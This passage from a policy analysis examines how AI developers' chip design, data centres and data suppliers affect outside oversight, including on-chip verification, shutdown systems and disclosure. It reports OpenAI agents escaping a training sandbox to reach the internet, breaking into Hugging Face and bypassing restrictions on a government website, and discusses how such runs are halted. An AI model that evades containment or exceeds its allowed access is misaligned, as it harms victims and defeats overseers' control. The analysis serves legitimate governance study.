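Anthropic is further behind than OpenAI. *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company had no dedicated chip team and might still decide only to buy chips. On 5 August it confirmed that it would develop a chip together with its future models (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). It advertised for engineers who had "shipped silicon" (The Next Web, *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*) and hired chip specialists from OpenAI and Google.

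A company of this size can afford to design its own chip. Cherney and Seetharaman's industry sources put the design cost at roughly half a billion dollars, which is less than five days' rent for SpaceX's machines on the December terms. Anthropic also plans to buy $36 billion of Google's AI chips, and a custom chip that saved 1.4% on that purchase would recover its design cost.

Time is a bigger obstacle. If Anthropic needs as long as OpenAI did, its first systems will arrive in early 2029. That helps to explain why it discussed buying MatX, a start-up that former Google engineers founded in 2023 to make training chips. MatX plans to deliver chips in volume from 2027. In *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX*, Cherney and Hu report that the price was roughly $7 billion and that the merger talks have since turned into a discussion about a partnership. They could not learn why the talks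 changed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic planned a $7bn takeover of chip startup MatX, then walked away* points out that MatX remains free to sell to everyone else. That is good for competition and helps oversight a little, because MatX will have a sales record for every developer that buys its chips, including Anthropic if it becomes a customer. A takeover would have turned Anthropic's purchases into internal transfers.

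Anthropic also announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, starting with data centres in Texas and New York that it is building with Fluidstack. As an outside company, Fluidstack will know at least the size and layout of the sites.

### The suppliers that remain

Nvidia is a merchant seller, a company that sells the same chips to many buyers. Its records show how many chips a developer bought and when, and its published specifications show how fast they are. When a developer switches to chips of its own design, Nvidia has no record of them.

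Broadcom still has to bill OpenAI for the chips it delivers, so its accounts could show a regulator much of what Nvidia's would have shown. But Broadcom is less able than Nvidia to refuse to supply a developer. Nvidia expects its chips to be in short supply through 2027, so it could quickly resell anything it withheld from one developer. Broadcom would struggle to find another buyer for chips built to OpenAI's design. The Next Web reports that Broadcom has also been seeking more than $60 billion in debt to fund chips destined for Anthropic. If it borrows that much, it will have a strong reason to keep delivering so that it can repay the loan. Its lenders will want to know how Anthropic is doing, but they will also want the chips to stay in use.

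As a developer's own engineers gain experience, they could take over the work of its design partner, Broadcom, and deal with the factory directly.

The factory is harder to replace. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. A chip factory, or foundry, prints many chips on each round wafer of silicon, so it can estimate a customer's supply:

**working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work**

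Suppose TSMC processes 10,000 wafers for a developer, each with room for 60 accelerator chips, and 70% of the chips work. The developer receives about 420,000 chips. If it tells a regulator that it has 200,000, TSMC's records would show the discrepancy.

Memory makers provide another check. Most large accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. If each accelerator in the example uses eight stacks, the developer must have obtained about 3.4 million stacks. A regulator could compare the memory makers' sales with the foundry's wafers without relying on the developer. The check would be weaker if one company supplied both the processor and the memory, as could happen with Samsung, which has been in talks with Anthropic about manufacturing its chip.

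TSMC is closer to being an arm's-length supplier than any cloud company is, because it neither develops frontier models nor sells access to them. But its records end when the chips leave the factory, so it cannot tell whether a developer uses them to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

| Outside party | If the developer buys Nvidia's chips | If the developer designs its own |
|---|---|---|
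| Merchant seller | Has a sales record; can refuse and resell | No role |
| Design partner | Works for Nvidia, if Nvidia uses one | Has a sales record; would lose heavily by refusing |
| Foundry | Knows Nvidia's total, but not each developer's share | Knows the developer's own total; can refuse future orders |
| Memory makers | Know Nvidia's total | May know the developer's total; can refuse future orders |
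| Export authorities | Can require a licence when chips cross a border | Can require a licence when chips cross a border |

A foundry may learn more about a developer that designs its own chip, because the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia eventually go to thousands of customers, while every wafer of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is for OpenAI. When a developer no longer buys from a merchant seller such as Nvidia, the seller's count of that developer's chips is lost. A law requiring foundries and memory makers to report deliveries for each chip design would recover most of that count.

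### Governance features inside the chip

Researchers and legislators have proposed building some oversight into the chip itself. The simplest idea is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and the smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

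Other proposals would control what the chip does. Under one, each chip would receive an allowance of operations. Once the chip had used its allowance, it would slow down until a regulator sent a new code. If 100,000 accelerators each had an allowance of 10²¹ operations, together they could perform 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. At the speed and utilisation of the earlier cloud example, they would use up their allowances in 29 days, and the developer would have to explain itself to the regulator before continuing. A chip could also keep a signed log of its work.

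The law is well behind these ideas. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025, which would require location verification for export-controlled advanced chips. The export rules of January and November 2026 put duties on exporters and data-centre operators instead, and the state laws on developers cover reports and audits, not hardware.

A location rule based on export controls would cover some chips that are never sold, because the controls apply when a chip crosses a border, even if its owner stays the same. The rule would apply if OpenAI shipped its Jalapeño chips to its own data centre abroad, but not if it installed them in Texas. A rule for chips installed in the US would need a different legal basis, such as a condition on training frontier models.

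A developer that designs its own chip could add such features more easily than Nvidia, which would have to satisfy thousands of customers with different needs. OpenAI designs the chip, the network and the software together, and further generations of the chip are on the way. Its engineers could build an operation counter into one of those generations without needing customers' approval.

AI developers have little reason to build controls for regulators into their own chips. Some controls would help OpenAI, for instance by making stolen chips useless, but a counter that a regulator could read would mainly restrict OpenAI. The company's June and August announcements describe the Jalapeño chip's memory, networking and software at length, but mention no feature that would let an outsider locate the chip, measure its work or stop it.

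In-house design makes governance features easier to add but harder to trust, because the developer may also install the chip's secret key and could then sign a false location or log. When Nvidia installs the key, a developer that buys the chip can't easily forge these records. For in-house chips, the foundry or an independent laboratory would have to install the keys, and inspectors would need to check the design for ways to bypass them.

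Developers might accept these features as part of a deal with each other. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. Neither company could safely slow down without knowing that the other had too, and a trustworthy counter in each company's chips would help to prove it. Such a deal might be good for safety but still raise competition problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the calls for a slowdown have already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

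### Whose building?

OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers OpenAI's own sites and partners' data centres, and Broadcom's chief executive named Microsoft as one partner. Where the chips are installed matters a great deal to oversight.

| Arrangement | Who else can count the chips? | Who else can see them running? | Who else can switch them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips in a rented data centre | Nvidia and the data centre's operator | The operator | The operator |
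| The developer's chips in a partner's data centre | Broadcom, TSMC and the partner | The partner | The partner |
| Nvidia's chips in the developer's data centre | Nvidia | The electricity company, roughly | The electricity company |
| The developer's chips in its own data centre | Broadcom and TSMC | The electricity company, roughly | The electricity company |

In every row, someone outside the company can count the chips. Whether they can also see the chips running and stop them quickly depends almost entirely on who runs the building. Microsoft has much of the same power over a Jalapeño chip in its data centre as it has over an Nvidia GPU it rents out. Nvidia has very little power over a GPU in OpenAI's own data centre. A developer's move into its own buildings therefore matters more for oversight than its move into chip design.

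SemiAnalysis notes that some data centre operators generate power on their own side of the meter, as xAI does at Colossus 2, to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Even the local utility then has only a partial record of the site's electricity consumption and can't shut the site down.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training environment that should have prevented it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timing from the company's incident report. The monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first contacted an outside chatbot. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took roughly two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually.

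OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It later described the lessons in *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, explains that frontier training now runs without internet access. The company also uses its strongest models to search for ways out.

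OpenAI has also built a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself breaks down. Before a model can produce output, the machines check that its job still has permission to run. They store the answer briefly to save time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. Engineers are trying to reduce this delay to zero. The halt works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their programs.

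This is a real improvement, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody, or the monitoring software, decides to act. With September's reaction times, the agent would still have had about 15 minutes online even if the decision to stop it had been immediate. Control Room also covers only research jobs. When employees start to use a new model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour.

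No outsider appears to have verified the pause. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, but Condon, reporting on 26 September, describes a decision made hours after the company disclosed other incidents on 25 September. Both accounts could be right if the company stopped some work at once and the rest later. A cloud company's logs could help settle the question. If OpenAI had run all the machines itself, every record of the pause would have come from OpenAI.

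### Who can see, check and stop a developer that supplies itself?

Outsiders can see chip deliveries and electricity use, but they need the developer's invitation to see more. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI. In that time they learned how the agents had behaved and worked together, which cloud bills and chip invoices could not have shown.

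The access was valuable, but it amounted to at most 18 working days for the whole team, on a subject that was already public. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter entirely secret. An accident that stays inside the developer's own data centre leaves no outside victim with such evidence. Even victims may learn of an incident late. According to TechSpot, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, but if staff disagree, its internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

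To check a developer's safety claims, outsiders would need the right to enter its facilities and demand records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It compares these documents with the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, where a regulator reads the case and can reject it. No American regulator had that power over a training run in 2026. The Senate has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and Congress can compel witnesses and documents, but Congress acts months after the event.

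It is also unclear whether any federal official could order OpenAI to halt a training run on American soil. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Stan also describes Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave companies in control of the shutdown mechanism. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September. On 18 September California's governor ordered state officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to test it regularly. President Trump opposes federal restrictions and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But in June his administration used an export order to take two of Anthropic's models offline, so it may be able to intervene under existing powers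 when it wants to.

Integration could make it easier to carry out a legal order to halt. Stan cites experts who doubt that a single switch would work, partly because large models run in data centres around the world and the developer may not control all of them. A developer that owned its sites and had a system like Control Room could obey an order within a minute. Officials would still need a way to confirm that it had obeyed. For example, inspectors could trigger an unannounced test halt and watch the power consumption fall.

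Without such an order, the developer's managers use the power to stop a run in what they see as the company's interests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though a committee of directors oversees their decisions. The leaders paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and halted their most valuable work in September. No supplier is known to have imposed a comparable pause on OpenAI for safety reasons. But both pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed the company, and OpenAI itself decided when the new safeguards were good enough for work to resume.

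## Google: chips, cloud and models under one owner

Google has for years combined its own chips, data centres, models and products, as OpenAI plans to do. It began running TPUs in its data centres in 2015 but did not announce them until 2016. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs and builds Gemini into Search, Workspace and other products. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, only Google had custom chips, power and models together in 2021, but Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had closed this gap by mid-2026. That judgement is generous to OpenAI, which expected to install few Jalapeño systems that year.

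Google's long record of integration makes it the best available test of the claim that integration strengthens oversight by making one owner responsible for everything. Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, so oversight can be compared when Google uses its own chips and when an outside customer uses the same kind of chip.

### How much computing Google has

Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The news site tbreak reports that Epoch put Google's share at about 25% of the world total, made up of 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. These are probably not counts of physical chips, because Epoch usually converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. Epoch also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from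 63% in early 2024, so a regulator that wanted to know where most AI computing happens could start with those five companies.

If Google has the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, a frontier training run could be hard to notice among its other computing. At a rounded speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 14 hours. A training run of that size spread over 90 days would use less than 1% of Google's capacity, so an electricity meter would not reveal it. Estimates based on electricity use are also harder when a company runs several kinds of chip, and Google introduced four new TPU systems in a single year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

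Google does not publish the share of its accelerators that outside customers use. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google began selling TPUs for customers' own premises in 2026 but still keeps most of them. Google Cloud's revenue reached $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% in a year, but that includes storage and software as well as accelerators. Gemini does not necessarily use all the accelerators that customers don't, since Google also has search results and advertisements to rank. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier developers' work.

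### Supplying Anthropic

Epoch AI names Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main sources of compute, although SpaceX has since become another large one. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom's part is about 3.5 gigawatts, more than ten times the capacity of Colossus 1. This adds to one gigawatt due in 2026 under an earlier Google agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Google does not make its chips alone, and Broadcom will help design and supply its future TPUs until 2031.

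Anthropic will get the 3.5 gigawatts "through Broadcom", according to a company filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus describe an equipment lease between Broadcom and an Anthropic subsidiary. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's lender as well as its supplier, which gives it another reason to keep delivering.

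Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. It owns about 14% of Anthropic and has pledged to invest up to $40 billion, according to the finance site Parameter. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, but the published contract does not show the revenue targets. If Anthropic paused a profitable model for safety reasons, it might miss a target and lose some of that funding.

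Google's shares in Anthropic are unlikely to give it much direct control. Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the directors, and a special founders' share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Google is more likely to influence Anthropic through the computing power and money that Anthropic needs.

Some TPUs will also be outside Google's own buildings. Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). These guarantees help Google sell TPUs, because a landlord is more willing to build for a young AI company if Google will pay the rent when the tenant cannot. In such a building, the operator may be better placed than Google to see the machines running and switch them off.

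### Who goes short when computing is scarce

Google could favour Gemini over its customers by keeping the newest TPUs for itself, delivering customers' machines late or limiting their use of its models. In an interview published on 20 October 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gets computing power first, and that Google then plans for its other businesses. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* reports that he called this "forgoing short-term revenues" but did not say how much revenue or capacity was involved.

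First call on capacity matters most when supply falls short of the plan. Suppose Google expects 100 units of capacity and plans to use 40 for research and 60 for customers, but late deliveries leave it with 80. If both took the same percentage cut, research would get 32 and customers 48. If research gets its full 40 first, customers get 40, which is a third less than planned instead of a fifth. A customer would see only its own shortage, so a regulator would need to know how much capacity Google's research received to find the cause.

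In June 2026 Google also capped the Gemini access of a competitor, Meta, because demand exceeded capacity. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a language model. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. The cap is weak evidence of discrimination, because Meta may have wanted more than Google could spare, and nobody has published a comparison with the limits Google set for other customers or its own products. Google had also leased short-term capacity elsewhere to help some of its cloud customers.

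New customers are more exposed to a shortage than Anthropic, which already has contracts. Pichai said that anyone now seeking capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get. But Anthropic's contracts also make it hard to leave if the service gets worse. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end the agreement if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Slightly late deliveries or slightly older chips might not count as a material breach.

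Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to treat the company well. At the $965 billion valuation Fortune reported, 14% of Anthropic was worth about $135 billion, roughly as much as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in October 2025. If rationing cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Google would lose nearly $7 billion on paper. The risk of such a loss would also discourage Google from suspending a dangerous model, as with Microsoft and OpenAI.

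Google is probably allowed to give priority to its own research under United States law. Pichai has acknowledged giving up revenue, but a court applying the Facebook test would probably accept frontier research as a legitimate business reason.

### What Google has disclosed

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm and describes how Google will test for them and respond. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rented their computing power, had published comparable documents in 2023.

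On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A Google manager explained that the release was experimental, although the public could already use it. Google published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting those commitments. It also told Time magazine that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, only after the public release.

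Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published a model card on the day of release in November 2025 and said the UK institute had received early access. In December, Google and the institute agreed to do more safety research together. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 that gave government testers access to major models before release, but Google was not part of those first agreements.

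The public learns little more from Google's filings under the California law. The company's summaries of risks from its internal models are exempt from public records requests under that law, so researchers cannot compare them with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

This record only partly supports the accountability argument. Because one company owned the chips, cloud and models, the parliamentarians knew exactly which company to write to, and Google could not blame a cloud supplier for the missing document. But the Seoul commitments were voluntary, so Google faced no penalty. The parliamentarians had no right to the documents and no power to punish delay.

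A single owner might help officials more in an emergency. If they needed to stop a Claude model running on leased TPUs, they might have to deal with Anthropic, Google, Broadcom and the building's operator, each with its own contract. If the model were Gemini, running on Google's machines, officials with the legal power to order a halt could send a single order to Google.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent testing. They also promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise would be especially useful from a company like Google, which controls most of the machines its models run on.

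Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google did not sign the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, and neither did Meta, the United States or China. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Google is missing from both published lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies and said others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories wanted quick results.

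Google's absence does not prove that it opposes common rules. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a US-led alliance in June 2026 to set rules for AI. The proposal did not lead to anything binding.

### Do developers that rent disclose more?

The Paris Call can be compared with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies could sign from summer 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

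| Developer | Main source of compute | EU code of practice, 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Rents | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Owns | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Owns | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Owns | Signed | Not listed |
| Meta | Owns | Refused | Not listed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Owns | Signed the safety chapter only | Not listed |

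Both developers that rent their compute signed the Paris Call, while only one of the five that own theirs, Microsoft, did. This could easily be chance. If three of the seven had signed at random, the probability that both renters would be among them is 3/7 × 2/6, or about 14%. Even if Microsoft had not signed, the probability that two signers picked at random would both be renters is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

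OpenAI and Anthropic also have more in common than renting. Both earn their money mainly from AI models, both presented themselves from the start as concerned with safety, and both called for a slowdown in 2026. Google, Amazon and Meta, by contrast, have large older businesses to protect. Seven companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Legal duty seems to matter more than integration in whether companies sign commitments. Google and Amazon both signed the European code, which was backed by a binding law, but are not among the signatories of the Paris Call, which was not. Meta and Google both own their data centres, but Meta did not sign the code, which suggests that the difference came from company policy.

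The renters also differ in how they document new models. In April 2025, while critics were waiting for Google's model card, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model was not at the frontier. The next month, Anthropic published a long report on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model. Among the companies with their own data centres, xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Google took less time than xAI but more than Anthropic.

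Integration probably affects financial disclosure. Analysts could use Anthropic's prospectus to separate the computing it used for research from the computing that served customers, as in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Alphabet has published accounts for more than two decades, but it groups the cost of developing its general AI models with various corporate costs. Both companies are subject to the same securities laws, but Anthropic's accounts show payments to other companies for rented accelerators, while Google's use of its own TPUs is internal.

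Even a contract between two companies may be poorly documented in public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, counting Google's stake and cloud contract separately. Both sides named each other in only four, and neither of Google's two relationships was among them.

Anthropic has also said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz. Its managers made that choice, and Google's could do the same while keeping all of its data centres.

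### The same chips with and without a customer

Comparing Gemini with Claude on Google's TPUs avoids some of the problems of comparing whole companies.

| Question | Gemini on Google's machines | Claude on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see? | Broadcom and TSMC know about chip deliveries; only Google sees the work | Google or the building's operator can see how busy the machines are; Broadcom has lease records |
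| Who can check? | Government testers can examine models that Google gives them, but have no outside record of training | A regulator could compare Anthropic's account with its suppliers' records |
| Who can stop? | Google at once; governments if the law allows; chip suppliers only by withholding future deliveries | Anthropic at once; also whoever runs the machines, within the contract |
| Whose interest does the power serve? | Google's | The suppliers', including Google as investor and competitor and Broadcom as lender |

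Anthropic's contracts give outsiders more means of oversight, although every supplier that could stop Claude would lose money by doing so. Google has no outside supplier with comparable records of Gemini's training. A regulator could fill part of this gap with reports from Google's chip suppliers and cloud customers. Broadcom and TSMC could report how many TPUs they had delivered, and outside customers could report how many they used. Subtracting the second figure from the first would give an upper limit on Google's own use.

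Suppose Google had 5 million TPUs and customers reported using 2 million. Google could then be using at most 3 million itself, and if it reported using only 1 million, it would have to explain how the other 2 million were being used. This method would not reveal individual training runs. To identify those, inspectors would need Google's job records and the right to check them against the machines.

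## Meta, SpaceX and Google: owning the sources of training data

Broadcom and TSMC have records of Google's chips, but nobody outside Google has a record of most of its training data. A developer can copy data at almost no cost, and the copying is not metered. A trillion tokens of English text (a token is a word or part of one) take up roughly four terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

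A dataset's size is also a poor guide to its value. Ten thousand worked solutions by a good mathematician may improve a model more than ten million web pages. Regulators therefore have no threshold for data comparable to the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They have to read contracts and terms of use to find out who may copy the data and for what purpose.

A data supplier has less power than a cloud company to stop a developer. It can withhold the next delivery, but it can't take back what the developer has already copied. Deleting the files doesn't undo their effect on a model already trained on them.

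### Meta and Scale AI

Developers pay people to write good answers, rank a model's replies and correct its mistakes. Scale AI organised this work, called data labelling, for most of the large developers. Verdict reports that Scale AI's annotators include historians and scientists with advanced degrees, whose annotations cost up to $100 each.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the shares carry no voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join a new Meta team working on "superintelligence". Scale said it would remain independent while doing much more business with Meta.

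Research & Development World then reported that Google was abandoning work worth $200 million a year because it did not want to share strategic information with a supplier aligned with Meta. Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving the supplier.

OpenAI's case is less clear. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 16 June that the company's finance chief intended to keep Scale as a supplier. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. A spokesperson said the phase-out had begun before Meta's deal, because OpenAI needed more specialised data.

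These departures do not look like input foreclosure. Scale did not refuse to serve any customer, and Meta's non-voting shares gave Meta no formal power to make it refuse. Other companies sold labelled data, and OpenAI already used several of them.

Partial ownership could still give Meta a motive for foreclosure. If Scale turned a customer away, Meta would bear only 49% of Scale's lost profit but keep all the profit from any sales that moved to its own products. If half of Google's $200 million was profit, losing Google would cost Scale $100 million a year and Meta $49 million. But Google would lose few sales to Meta if it could buy similar labels elsewhere.

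The better explanation is that rivals were protecting their secrets. Annotations cost up to $100 each, so $200 million pays for at least two million of them, and a competitor could learn from them what Google was trying to teach its models. Arm's licensees had only predicted that they would stop sharing confidential information with a supplier owned by a competitor, but Google reportedly did stop, although it declined to comment.

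Meta's deal with Scale probably helped rival labelling firms, which could bid for the work Scale lost, but it made oversight harder. Before June 2025, a regulator could have learned from Scale alone what several leading developers were teaching their models. As customers left, that information spread across several labelling firms, and Scale became less independent of Meta. A regulator could still compare Scale's records with Meta's, because Scale remains a separate company with its own invoices.

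### What data suppliers can tell investigators

A data supplier can keep provenance records, which show each item's source, labeller and licence. It also holds its own copy of its contract with the developer. A court can order either side to produce the contract, so the developer can't conceal the terms by losing its copy.

The supplier's workers may notice problems too. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their employer, Sama, had also begun collecting images for a separate OpenAI project, and some of the images were illegal under US law. Sama then ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect illegal images and blamed a miscommunication.

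Sama did what many advocates of oversight hope an arm's-length supplier will do. It saw a problem and stopped work, and its staff and documents later let journalists reconstruct what had happened. But it could not stop OpenAI from hiring another supplier. Annotators also see only their own tasks and may not know which model will use their work. They have little protection if they speak out. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of the developer, which probably excludes an annotator at another firm.

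### SpaceX, X and Cursor

One of SpaceX's two large sources of data is the social network X, which it acquired along with xAI. xAI trains Grok on X's posts. Since June 2025, X's standard terms for outside software developers have barred them from using posts to train foundation models. This denies rivals data that SpaceX can still use, but the harm to competition is probably limited because rivals can find recent conversation elsewhere.

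The second source is Cursor, the coding tool. In April 2026, SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it (AP, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). In June, it reached a binding agreement to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). The merger took effect on 14 August, and Anysphere is now a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026).

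A coding session can record what the programmer asked for, what the model suggested, and whether the programmer accepted, changed or rejected the suggestion. This is similar to the feedback that AI developers buy from labelling firms, except that the programmers pay to use the tool. Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, quotes Cursor as saying that SpaceX's GPUs will give it "the compute to build stronger models". Cursor's session records are an obvious source of training data for those models.

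Buying Cursor does not automatically give SpaceX permission to train on every session, because that permission depends on Cursor's terms of use and each customer's settings. Before the takeover, customers could turn on a privacy mode that kept their code out of training. It is unclear whether SpaceX has changed the data terms since August. Customers can read any new terms the company publishes, but they can't see whether its engineers follow them.

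SpaceX may also learn from Cursor's records where Anthropic's and OpenAI's models succeed and fail. Google could protect its plans by leaving Scale, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to withdraw their models from Cursor and lose sales.

If SpaceX had paid the $10 billion to work with Cursor instead of merging with it, the two companies would probably have needed a contract about any data they exchanged, and a court could have obtained it. SpaceX can now move the same data between its own subsidiaries without a contract with an outside company.

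Users and regulators can still intervene. In July 2024 users of X noticed a default setting that allowed the company to train Grok on their posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court the next month, and X agreed to stop using the public posts it had collected from European users for training between May and August. The commission's legal power did not depend on a supplier, but data protection law covers only personal data, so it would not help much with data such as a set of chemistry problems.

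### Google's search data and its monitor

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Because the order is a remedy for a proven violation, competitors don't have to meet the legal tests for access to an essential facility.

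The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia contains the terms. It took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years.

| What Google must supply | What it includes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Index data | The address of each web page, when Google first saw and last crawled it, and its spam score | Does not include the text of the pages |
| User data | Data from US users behind two of Google's statistical models, GLUE and RankEmbed | At least two releases, after privacy safeguards are in place; no algorithms or trained language models |
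| Search results | Live results for queries from a competitor's US users | Five-year licence; in the first year, no more than 40% of the competitor's US queries |

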